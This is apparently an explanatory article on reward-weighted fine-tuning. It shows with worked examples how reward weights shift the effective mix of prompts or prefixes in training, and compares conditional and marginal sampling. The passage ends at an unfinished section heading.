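# Distribution mismatch between contexts and rewards in reward-weighted fine-tuning

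## Training a policy on reward-weighted data

In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the trainer collects sampled outputs, scores them, and fits the model to them by supervised learning, weighting each output in proportion to its score. Roboticists have used the method to train controllers for mechanical arms, and developers of language models use it, often under other names, to train models that answer questions or solve mathematical problems. The weights are meant to change which output follows a given situation, but they also change how much each situation counts in training. This side effect has no agreed name. Whether it does harm depends on whether the situations come from a user's prompts, the model's own earlier choices, or an environment such as the one a robot moves in.

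### Contexts, outputs and policies

A context x is the information the model has before it acts, and an output y is what it then produces. For a language model, the context may be a mathematical question and the output a worked answer. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the context is a task such as an ambiguous question, and the output is the series of clarifying questions the model asks a user. (The paper later appeared at NeurIPS as *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*.) In robotics, the context is the robot's state, such as its joint positions and velocities and the acceleration its hand should follow, and the output is a motor command.

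A policy π(y|x) is a probability distribution over outputs y given a context x. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and sampling draws one of them. The reward r(x,y) is a number that rates an output in its context. Contexts have a distribution p(x), which in the simplest case the policy cannot influence, because users' prompts don't depend on how the model will answer.

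Maximum-likelihood training fits a policy to a set of context-output pairs by making the outputs in the set as probable as possible. In practice the trainer minimises the average of −log π(y|x), a quantity that is zero when the policy gives the recorded output probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Developers of language models call this supervised fine-tuning. It reproduces whatever the data contain, bad outputs as well as good ones. Reward-weighted training puts a non-negative factor w(x,y) in front of each term:

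L(π) = − average over sampled pairs of w(x,y) log π(y|x)

The contexts in this average come from p(x) and the outputs from q(y|x), the policy that produced the data. That policy may be an earlier version of the same model, a different model or a human demonstrator. If every weight is 1, the formula is ordinary maximum likelihood.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose there is only one prompt, and the data policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. A has weight 1 and B has weight 4. Out of 100 samples, about 80 are A and about 20 are B, so each answer has a total weight of about 80. The two answers therefore count equally in the weighted loss, and the policy that minimises it gives each a probability of 0.5.

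The general rule needs one more quantity, the normalising constant Z(x), which is the average weight of outputs sampled in context x. Here Z = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The policy that minimises the loss is

π(y|x) = q(y|x) w(x,y) / Z(x)

which gives 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 for both answers. This distribution is the tilted conditional: the data policy, tilted towards outputs with high weight and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the minimum, divide the loss for this prompt by Z. The products q(y|x)w(x,y) then become proper probabilities, and what remains is the average of −log π under those probabilities. An average of that form is smallest when π equals the distribution over which it runs. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive the same update for sequences of actions, where the expected future reward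 of an action takes the place of the weight and the expected future reward of the state takes the place of Z.

The average weight in the example rises from 1.6 to 2.5. The gain of 0.9 equals the variance of the weights under the data policy, 1.44, divided by Z. An exact fit therefore never lowers the average weight, and raises it unless all outputs the data policy produces have the same weight.

Multiplying both weights by 10 would not change the new policy, because Z would also grow tenfold and cancel the factor. Adding a constant to both weights would change it. If the constant is 20, the weights become 21 and 24, and the new policy is about 0.78 and 0.22, which is almost the same as the old one.

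### Three kinds of weight

Trainers usually turn rewards into weights in one of three ways. If the rewards of A and B are 1 and 4, and the data policy is again 0.8 and 0.2, the choice makes a large difference to the result of a single fit:

| Weight | Weight of A | Weight of B | Z | New probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| exp(r/β) with β = 3 | 1.40 | 3.79 | 1.88 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
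| exp(r/β) with β = 1 | 2.72 | 54.60 | 13.09 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| Filter that accepts only B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 and 1 |

The raw reward is the simplest weight, and Mukherjee and colleagues use it in the basic version of their algorithm. It must be non-negative, so a trainer whose rewards can fall below zero must first use a known lower bound to shift them. The size of the shift matters, as the weights of 21 and 24 show.

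The exponentiated reward exp(r/β) is positive for any r. Adding a constant to all rewards multiplies all weights by the same factor, which cancels within a context. The parameter β, often called the temperature, sets how sharply the weights separate good outputs from mediocre ones. When rewards are partly random, the exponential can give more weight to an output with a lower average reward. For example, with β = 1, an output whose reward is 0 or 2 with equal chance has an average weight of about 4.2, while an output whose reward is always 1.1 has a weight of about 3.0. Štrupl and colleagues point out more generally that exponential and similar transformations, which earlier work had taken to be harmless, can change which policy is optimal.

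Filtering gives accepted outputs weight 1 and rejected outputs weight 0, so the trainer deletes the rejected ones. The tilted conditional is then the data policy conditioned on success. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of every wrong answer drops to zero. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Z(x) is the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer to the prompt is correct. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that filtering has the same objective with a reward of 0 or 1, though it looks less like reinforcement learning than the other two methods do. Mukherjee and colleagues object that a threshold discards information whenever the underlying reward has more than two levels. This objection doesn't apply to math problems with a single right answer, for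 which filtering is best suited.

### From relative payoffs to language models

The idea goes back to the relative payoff procedure, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a static problem and gave conditions under which the procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even though it may change the parameters by large amounts in one step. They did this by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning weights to possible explanations of the data and refitting a model to the weighted data.

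In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) extended this to a robot whose best action depends on its state, and named the method "reward-weighted regression". If the policy is a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on features of the state, maximising the weighted likelihood is weighted least squares regression. Peters and Schaal used weights of the form τ exp(−τr), where r is a positive cost, and re-estimated τ in every round. In a one-dimensional example, this made learning converge four times as fast as a fixed τ. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. An arm with seven joints needed about six hours and tracked nearly as well, although its commands were further from the optimum.

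Language-model researchers came to the filtering version largely through data augmentation. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They took a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training question. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added these to the original data and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model in the same family did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the lack of variety in its correct solutions. Removing duplicates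 departs slightly from pure 0-or-1 weighting, because a solution that the model finds fifty times counts only once.

By 2025 the link to the robotics literature was explicit. Mukherjee and colleagues, and Qin and Springenberg, start from reinforcement learning's usual goal of maximizing average reward. They derive the weighted log-likelihood (the weighted loss with its sign reversed) as a lower bound on that average, up to a constant. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (July 2026) goes further and treats reinforcement learning for language models in general as training on the model's own outputs, reweighted by a verifier (a procedure that checks answers). It also notes that many recent methods replace the reward with a weight that depends on each problem's average solve rate. Such weights can be negative for wrong answers, which puts them outside the loss above, but the question of how much each problem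 should count is the same.

### Why the exponential form is special

The exponential weight has a justification that the other two lack. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often do not want the highest reward at any price, because a model that drifts too far from its starting point may lose fluency or variety. They therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy q. The KL divergence KL(π‖q) is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of log π(y|x)/q(y|x); it is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For one context, write t(y|x) for the tilted conditional with weights exp(r/β). Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward and the penalty combine under one logarithm, and the whole objective becomes

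β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖t)

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the remaining term reaches its best value, zero, only when π = t. The exponentially tilted conditional is therefore the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short self-contained proof along these lines and traces the result through control theory in the 2000s to language models in the 2020s, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

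With β = 3, the KL-regularised optimum in the two-answer example is 0.60 and 0.40, as in the table. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) states the usual objective for language models, an average over prompts, and gives the tilted solution for each prompt separately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates that solution without training by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the original model and giving each an exponential weight, divided by the sum of the weights for that prompt.

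In a single context, weighted maximum likelihood with the same weights minimises KL(t‖π), whereas KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖t). Both have the same optimum, t, if the policy can match it exactly. If it cannot, weighted maximum likelihood tends to spread probability over all the outputs that are plausible under t, while KL-regularised reinforcement learning may concentrate on only some of them.

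### One fit or repeated rounds

A trainer can fit the policy to a single dataset or sample new data from the improved policy and continue training. A fixed dataset also fixes the distribution the policy is trained toward. In the two-answer example with weights 1 and 4, more passes over the same samples move the policy toward probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 but never past them, even though always giving answer B would earn a higher reward.

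Because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, the weighted log-likelihood plus a constant is a lower bound on the average reward. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the bound is exact only where the new policy equals the data policy. For a policy that gives A and B probability 0.5 each, the bound is about 1.96, while the true average is 2.5. For a policy that always answers B, the true average is 4, but the bound is minus infinity because the data contain answer A and the policy gives it zero probability. Maximising the bound is safe in that the average reward can't fall below it, but it can rule out policies with a higher average reward, such as this one.

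Drawing new samples from the fitted policy changes the target for the next fit. In the example, a second round raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8, and a third raises it to about 0.94, because each round multiplies the odds in favour of B by four. This is the original, iterative form of reward-weighted regression, which Štrupl and colleagues prove converges to an optimal policy under idealised conditions. With filtering, one exact fit already removes every rejected output, so a second round on the same prompt changes nothing. Further rounds of filtering help in practice only because real fits are inexact and finite samples miss some correct answers. A trainer who resamples after every small gradient step, rather than after every complete fit, is using a policy-gradient method, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models.

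An intermediate option is to multiply each weight by π(y|x)/q(y|x), the ratio of the current policy's probability to the data policy's, so that old samples can be used in place of fresh ones. These ratios can become very large, so many algorithms cap them, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave them out. Qin and Springenberg add a version of them back to tighten the bound.

All of these calculations concern a single prompt, so Z is a common factor and cancels. A real training set has thousands of prompts, and the weighted loss adds up their contributions without dividing each by its own Z(x). If sampled answers have an average weight of 1.6 on one prompt and 0.16 on another, an answer to the first prompt counts, on average, ten times as much in training the policy that has to serve both.

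## How reward weights change the mix of contexts

The tenfold difference between prompts with average weights of 1.6 and 0.16 follows from rearranging the weighted loss, and this rearrangement is valid for any non-negative weights and any policy.

### The loss, context by context

With a finite number of contexts and outputs, the loss is

L(π) = − Σx p(x) Σy q(y|x) w(x,y) log π(y|x)

By the definition of the tilted conditional t(y|x), the product q(y|x)w(x,y) equals Z(x)t(y|x). Z(x) does not depend on the output and can move outside the inner sum:

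L(π) = Σx p(x) Z(x) × [ − Σy t(y|x) log π(y|x) ]

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy between the tilted conditional t and the policy π, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over outputs drawn from t. It equals KL(t‖π) plus the entropy of t, which does not depend on the policy. Training therefore minimises the sum of KL(t‖π) over contexts, with each context x weighted by p(x)Z(x).

Dividing the loss by the average weight over all contexts, Z̄ = Σx p(x)Z(x), does not move its minimum. It turns the coefficients into probabilities:

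p_w(x) = p(x) Z(x) / Z̄

Reward-weighted training is thus ordinary maximum likelihood with outputs from t and contexts from p_w instead of p. If p is split equally between the two prompts with average weights of 1.6 and 0.16, they make up 91% and 9% of p_w. Filtering changes the number of training examples per prompt in the same way. If two prompts have pass rates of 90% and 10%, and each is sampled a thousand times, filtering leaves about 900 examples for the first and 100 for the second.

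The notation can hide this change in the mix of contexts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reward-weighted regression to connect supervised fine-tuning of language models with reinforcement learning. It treats a prompt and its response as one trajectory but writes the trajectory's probability as π(y|x), which leaves out the distribution of prompts.

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, derive the same decomposition for an agent that moves through a series of states. They show that when all expected returns are positive, each step of REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, is a gradient step on a sum over states. Each term is the product of the state's frequency, its value (the expected future reward from there), and the KL divergence between the tilted conditional and the policy. The value factor is therefore also present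 in ordinary reinforcement learning, at least at the start of each update. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a related algorithm that normalises exponential weights within each state, does not favour states of high value.

### Policies without restrictions

A policy that stores a separate distribution for every context, like a lookup table, can bring each KL term to zero independently. Multiplying a term by a positive number does not move its minimum, so the fitted policy equals the tilted conditional whether a context has 91% of the weight or 9%. But if Z(x) = 0, as for a prompt the data policy never solves, the term vanishes and the loss does not constrain the policy in that context.

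Štrupl and colleagues work with policies of this unrestricted kind. With Q(s,a) for the expected discounted future reward of an action and V(s) for that of the state, their update for round n is

π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) Q_n(s,a) / V_n(s)

The derivation rescales the product of visit frequency, action probability and Q into a joint distribution over states and actions, then splits it into a distribution over states and a distribution over actions in each state. The best policy matches the distribution over actions in each state. The visit frequency cancels out of that distribution because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

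They prove that, as with a single prompt, no update lowers the value of any state, and that repeated updates converge to the optimal values while the policy concentrates on the best actions. The theorem requires strictly positive rewards, an initial policy that gives every action some probability, exact expectations instead of finite samples, and some technical conditions such as continuity. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the error after n updates is at most a constant times αⁿ, with α = 2λ/(0.9 + 1.1λ). λ is the value of the best suboptimal action divided by the value of the optimal one, in the state where this ratio is highest. For example, α is 0.69 when λ is 0.5, and 0.95 when λ is 0.9. The formula for α does not include the visit frequencies. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower.

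Štrupl and colleagues remark that when a policy cannot match every tilted conditional, the distribution over states determines how much each mismatch counts. Approximation error therefore gets more weight in states that the agent visits often and that have a high value. They leave convergence in this setting to future work and expect a local optimum at best. The remark applies to every neural network policy, because the network's parameters affect its outputs in many contexts at once.

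### One parameter for two prompts

The smallest example of a restricted policy has one parameter and two equally common prompts, now labeled A and B. Both prompts have the same two possible answers, a and b, and the data policy gives each answer half the time. The new policy must give answer a with the same probability, θ, on both prompts. The weights are the raw rewards.

| Prompt | Reward of a | Reward of b | Z | Tilted probability of a | Share of total weight |
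|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 86% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 14% |

A single θ cannot equal both targets, 0.75 and 0.25. For a policy of this form, the loss is lowest at their weighted average, 0.86 × 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.68. If the trainer rescales the weights so that both prompts have the same total (per-context normalisation), the best value is θ = 0.5, so training leaves θ unchanged.

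The average reward is 0.225 + 0.25θ, so plain weighting earns 0.39 and equal weighting 0.35. Plain weighting does better because the choice of answer matters more on A, where a earns 0.6 more than b, than on B, where a earns 0.1 less. The gap widens with further rounds on fresh samples. Plain weighting multiplies the odds of answer a by about 2.1 in every round and approaches θ = 1, which earns 0.475, while equal weighting stays at θ = 0.5, which earns 0.35.

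Ghosh and colleagues prove that if a policy has a lower weighted loss than the current policy on the current policy's own data, it also has a higher expected reward. The result covers restricted policies and inexact fits, but it requires raw positive rewards as weights, as in plain weighting. Equal weighting has no such guarantee. For example, if the rewards on B were 0.01 and 0.09, equal weighting would lower θ from 0.5 to 0.425 and the average reward from 0.325 to about 0.306, whereas plain weighting would raise the average reward to 0.377. This favours plain weighting for trainers who want to maximise the average reward, though not all do.

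Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, using a policy that shared the same parameters across all states. Instead of weighting by raw returns, they raised the expected returns to a power above 1, which favours the best actions more strongly. An unrestricted policy would still have converged to the optimum, but the shared-parameter policy learned faster at first and then settled on a suboptimal solution. It reached the optimum when they gradually lowered the power to 1, or when they replaced the KL divergence with a different measure of mismatch. The power changes both the tilted conditionals and the mix of states, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

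### The scale and offset of rewards

The comparison between 0.39 and 0.35 makes sense only if a unit of reward on prompt A is worth as much as a unit on prompt B. Suppose a different grader scores B on a scale six times as large, so the rewards there are 0.30 and 0.90. The tilted probability of a on B is still 0.25, but Z(B) rises from 0.10 to 0.60, so the two prompts now have equal weight and θ falls from 0.68 to 0.5. With a factor of 60, θ would be 0.30. If the first grader's units were the right ones, the factor of 6 has reduced the average reward from 0.39 to 0.35, but if the new units are right, every θ gives the same average reward.

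Putting all rewards in the same range does not solve this problem. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for instance, assumes rewards between 0 and 1. All four rewards in the original table lie in that range, and A still has six times as much weight as B.

Adding a constant c to all rewards on one prompt has a different effect, which depends on the type of weight:

| Change to one prompt's rewards | Weight | Tilted conditional | Z(x) |
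|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c | r | unchanged | multiplied by c |
| Multiply by c | exp(r/β) | as if the temperature were β/c | changes by an amount that depends on the rewards |
| Add c | r | closer to the data policy if c > 0 | increases by c |
| Add c | exp(r/β) | unchanged | multiplied by exp(c/β) |

With raw rewards, adding a large constant to the rewards on one prompt can reverse the ranking of the two methods. If both rewards on B rise by 10, to 10.05 and 10.15, they still differ by 0.1, and always answering a is still best. But B now has 94% of the weight, and its tilted conditional is almost an even split. Plain weighting gives θ = 0.51, while equal weighting gives θ = 0.62 and earns more reward. Z(x) measures the level of the rewards on a prompt, but the benefit of changing the policy there depends on the differences between those rewards. Plain weighting did well in the original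 example because the prompt with the higher reward level also had the larger difference.

Under exponential weighting, such an offset changes a prompt's share of the total weight but leaves the relative weights of its responses the same. With the original rewards and β = 1, prompt B has 37% of the weight and θ is 0.58. Adding 2 to both rewards on B multiplies its Z by 7.4, raises its share to 81% and lowers θ to 0.51. Lower temperatures amplify the effect. At β = 0.1, an offset of only 0.5 multiplies Z by almost 150.

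Ghosh and colleagues describe exponential weighting as invariant to a shift in the rewards. This is correct when the shift is the same for all rewards, because it multiplies every Z(x) by the same number and leaves the mix of contexts unchanged. A shift that differs between prompts changes the mix. Such shifts can easily occur in practice. A reward model trained only on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt learns differences in quality, but those choices do not determine what constant it adds to the rewards for each prompt.

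KL-regularised reinforcement learning does not have this sensitivity. In its objective, β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖t), the KL term has the same coefficient, β, in every context. Adding c to the rewards on one prompt raises β log Z(x) by c but leaves the KL term unchanged, even if the policy is restricted. When contexts share parameters, the two methods can therefore weight contexts differently, as well as measure a mismatch differently.

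### Limited capacity

Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called covariate shift, in which the training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs the model will later receive, but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the weights themselves create such a shift. Training contexts follow p_w, contexts in use follow p, and the relation to learn is the tilted conditional.

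*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the classic result for maximum likelihood, which Shimodaira published in 2000. If the model class contains the true relation, maximum likelihood finds it in the limit of many samples, whatever the distribution of inputs. If not, the fit minimises the KL divergence for the training inputs, and the result can be far from the best model for the inputs in use. For example, a straight line fitted to y = x² by least squares has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A model that can represent parabolas recovers the same curve from either range.

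Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the result to kernel ridge regression, whose model class can range from straight lines to very rich sets of functions. They prove that its predictions converge to the best approximation in the class, which depends on the weights unless the class contains the true function. Adding parameters brings a model closer to the case where the weights do not matter, which fits the observation that large neural networks are relatively robust to covariate shift. Their proof does not cover language models, but it suggests that a skewed mix of prompts should matter less for a large model with spare capacity than for a small one.

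The standard remedy for covariate shift weights each training example by the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in training. Here that ratio is p(x)/p_w(x), which is proportional to 1/Z(x), so the remedy amounts to per-context normalisation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the model class contains the true conditional distribution, unweighted maximum likelihood needs fewer samples than the weighted version. The unweighted version also works when the ratio has no upper limit, as can happen when Z(x) comes close to zero.

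### Few samples

Even a policy that can represent every tilted conditional has to learn them from finite data. Suppose a trainer keeps only correct answers, and prompts A and B have pass rates of 0.6 and 0.1. With four samples per prompt, the chance of getting no correct answers, and therefore no training examples, is 3% for A and 66% for B. Rescaling cannot correct for a prompt that has no training examples.

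The effect persists when every prompt has some examples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* gives a bound on the prediction error that is proportional to a quantity comparing the information the training inputs carry about the parameters with the information that matters in use. For a policy with one separate parameter per prompt, this quantity is the sum of p(x)/p_w(x) over prompts. It is 2 for a balanced set of two prompts, and about 4.1 when A supplies 86% of the accepted answers and B 14%, so the error bound roughly doubles for the same number of accepted answers. Almost all of the increase comes from prompt B, which has few examples.

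### Stopping early

The context factor also acts as a learning rate. In gradient descent, the push on the policy from context x is proportional to p(x)Z(x), so the policy approaches its target more slowly on a context with a low Z. This happens even when contexts share no parameters. Suppose each prompt in the table has its own parameter (the log-odds of answer a), both probabilities of a start at 0.5, and the policy is trained with small gradient steps on the raw rewards. When the probability of a on prompt A has risen to 0.74, near its target of 0.75, the probability on prompt B has fallen only to about 0.385, less than half of the way to its target of 0.25. Stopping there would leave the policy far from its target on B, although both prompts would reach their targets with enough further steps.

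Experiments with neural networks also show the effect of weights fading during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the classifiers predicted the heavier class more often. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had almost no visible effect, and classifiers with different weights agreed with one another about as often as classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect.

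Their explanation is that a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, and then has no errors to trade off against each other. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found the same dependence on capacity in a small replication. The data were two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. After 10,000 passes, the weights still affected the boundary learned by logistic regression, but not the one learned by a network with 64 hidden units.

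These findings carry over to reward-weighted fine-tuning only in part. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, not contexts, and every example had a single label. By contrast, no policy can bring the loss on a tilted conditional of 0.75 and 0.25 to zero, and a policy with limited capacity keeps trading off its fit on one prompt against its fit on another. Fine-tuning of language models also tends to run for a few passes over the data, which is closer to the early phase of training, when weights have a clear effect. Vo did test weights on inputs, by merging cats with dogs and cars with trucks and changing the mix within each merged class. But all versions of the classifier had a validation accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes, so we can conclude little from the lack of a difference between them.

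### An argument that the factor is harmless

Mollaysa, Paige and Kalousis (2020), in *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models*, argue that a trainer can drop a factor of this kind without biasing the outputs. Their models take a requested property as the context and generate something meant to have it, such as a molecule with certain chemical properties or a Python expression that evaluates to a given integer. The reward decreases exponentially with the distance between the requested property and the output's actual property.

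For each request, they train the model towards the distribution over outputs proportional to the reward. They cannot sum the rewards of all possible molecules, so they normalise over the examples in the training set instead. This makes the loss for each request wrong by a factor equal to the total reward of the training examples divided by the total reward of all possible outputs. They ignore this factor because it depends only on the request. They write that it could make some requests "more important" than others during training, but should not directly bias what the model generates for a given request.

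This is correct for an unrestricted policy trained to convergence, because of the same cancellation that Štrupl and colleagues use. The models in the paper don't meet those conditions, because Mollaysa and colleagues trained a single three-layer recurrent network for all requests and stopped early when validation performance got worse. When requests share parameters, a factor that differs between them can change the compromise the network makes, just as a sixfold change in scale moved θ from 0.68 to 0.5.

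They also argue that, regardless of the network's capacity, the factor should be almost the same for every request. If it is constant, dropping it changes nothing for any policy. The factor would vary widely only if the training set lacked important kinds of output for some requests but not for others. For QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules, they put the factor's expected value at 1.0 because the collection lists all molecules with up to nine heavy atoms. An average of 1.0 does not rule out variation between requests, but a complete list makes large variation unlikely.

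That second argument does not apply to model-generated answers that a trainer filters for correctness. The factor is then the pass rate, so a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time counts 90 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. For such data, the case for ignoring the factor depends on the model's capacity and the length of training, and it covers only outputs for a given context. Mollaysa and colleagues acknowledge that the factor may affect unconditional generation, where the context is not fixed in advance.

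## Conditional sampling and marginal sampling

In unconditional generation, the model writes the context as well as the output, so favouring contexts with a high Z(x) changes what the model produces, however flexible the policy is. In this case, two sampling procedures that use the same weights give different results, and the trainer has to decide which one the model should imitate.

### Definitions

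Conditional sampling leaves the distribution of contexts alone. The sampler draws x from p(x) and then y from the tilted conditional, so a pair has probability

c(x,y) = p(x) q(y|x) w(x,y) / Z(x)

Marginal sampling draws whole pairs in proportion to their weight:

m(x,y) = p(x) q(y|x) w(x,y) / Z̄

The two formulas differ only in the divisor, so m(x,y)/c(x,y) = Z(x)/Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of Z(x) over contexts, as before. The procedures therefore agree on every pair if and only if Z(x) is the same in every context that occurs. The ratio requires a positive Z(x), because conditional sampling has nothing to draw from in a context where Z(x) = 0. Marginal sampling never selects such a context.

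Summing m(x,y) over outputs gives p(x)Z(x)/Z̄, the distribution p_w that the weighted loss puts on contexts. Given a context, both procedures draw y from the same tilted conditional, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing answers to a single prompt.

### A text of two tokens

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context for each token is the text before it, called its prefix. In a simple example, the first token of a text is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A good ending follows with probability 0.9 after 0 and 0.1 after 1. Good endings have weight 4 and bad endings weight 1.

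| Text | Weight | Data policy | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, good | 4 | 0.45 | 0.486 | 0.72 |
| 0, bad | 1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 1, good | 4 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.08 |
| 1, bad | 1 | 0.45 | 0.346 | 0.18 |
| All good endings | | 50% | 64% | 80% |

The last column is each text's original probability times its weight, divided by the total, 2.5. Conditional sampling keeps the first token at 50/50 and reweights only the ending. The average weight is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 after 0 and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 after 1, so the probability of a good ending becomes 3.6/3.7 = 97% after 0 and 0.4/1.3 = 31% after 1, or 64% overall. To restore the 80% implied by the last column, the sampler must also draw the first token in proportion to the average weights, 3.7 and 1.3, which makes it 0 in 74% of texts.

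If the weights are exp(r/β), fixing the distribution of the first token can lower the maximum of the KL-regularised objective. A policy free to choose both tokens can reach β log Z̄, or 0.92β, while one that must keep the first token at 50/50 can reach only β times the average of log Z(x), or 0.79β. The difference is always β KL(p‖p_w), which is zero only when Z(x) is constant.

With a filter that accepts only good endings, both procedures produce only good endings, but the mix of accepted texts differs. The first token is 0 in half of the accepted texts under conditional sampling and in 90% of them under marginal sampling.

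### Prompts and prefixes

Conditional sampling is right when users choose the prompts. If 0 and 1 were two questions that users ask equally often, half of all answers would be to question 1, whatever distribution of questions was used in training. With these tilted conditionals, 64% of the answers would be good. The 80% figure would apply if users asked question 0 three times out of four.

Marginal sampling is right for anything the model writes itself. If 0 and 1 are two ways of starting an answer, the model can choose the better one more often, but conditional sampling prevents this. Answering a user's question needs both procedures, because the prompt should keep its distribution while the weights apply jointly to everything after it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) follows this division in its notation. It describes a language model as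 a policy whose states are prefixes and whose actions are symbols, but it gives the target distribution one normalising constant for each externally supplied context, and none for the prefixes inside the output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also define the tilted distribution over complete responses and note that each prompt has its own constant.

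A policy consists of one distribution per state. Prompts and answer prefixes are both states, which can make the difference between them easy to miss. The trainer can choose the best distribution for each prompt independently, but not for each prefix of an answer, because the distribution at an early prefix determines how often the model reaches each later one.

Some contexts, such as web search results, are neither chosen freely by a user nor written by the model. Search results depend partly on the model's query and partly on chance, which adds another difficulty for reward weighting. In diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, a fixed distribution of starting noise leaves the same gap as a fixed first token.

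### Weighting every token of a complete answer

The ordinary weighted loss handles prefixes correctly without any calculation of Z. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

w(x,y) log π(y|x) = Σᵢ w(x,y) log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The final weight multiplies the term for every token, including those the model wrote long before the outcome was clear. In 1,000 samples of the two-token text, about 500 start with 0 and have a total weight of 1,850, while the other 500 have a total weight of 650. The fitted policy therefore starts with 0 in 74% of texts, and because it also learns the tilted endings, 80% of its texts end well.

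The shift in contexts is also harmless here for a policy with limited capacity, at least if it fits the first token well. When the policy learns endings, the prefix 0 has 74% of the training weight, and the fitted model will write 0 in 74% of its texts, so the mix of prefixes is the same in training and in use. With users' prompts, Z(x) makes the mix of prompts in training differ from the mix in use.

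Dividing by the average weight at each prefix can therefore make the policy worse. If the trainer divides the weights of all texts that start with 0 by 3.7, and of all texts that start with 1 by 1.3, each group has a total weight of 500. The fitted policy then goes back to a 50/50 first token and 64% good endings. Dividing only the terms for the ending, and keeping the full weight on the first token, is less harmful. This does not change the target of an unrestricted policy, but it trains the endings on a 50/50 mix of prefixes, which is not the mix the model will produce.

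The preference for good prefixes also disappears if the trainer collects partial texts, samples several continuations of each, and computes the loss on the continuations alone. This loss has no term for the first token, so the model does not learn to prefer 0, except perhaps by accident through shared parameters. A perfect score on the continuations would not reveal the problem, because each continuation would follow the correct tilted conditional.

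The opposite mistake is to include the prompt's tokens in the loss. The weighted log-likelihood of the whole sequence is w(x,y) log π(x) + w(x,y) log π(y|x), and the first term teaches the model to write prompts with distribution p_w. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, as in the earlier filtering example, the model learns to write the easier question nine times as often as the harder one. This does not change the ideal answer to either question. But learning to write prompts uses up capacity, and if the developer later asks the model to invent new training questions, easy ones will be overrepresented. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss removes the first term but does not change the weight on the second.

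### The next-token rule

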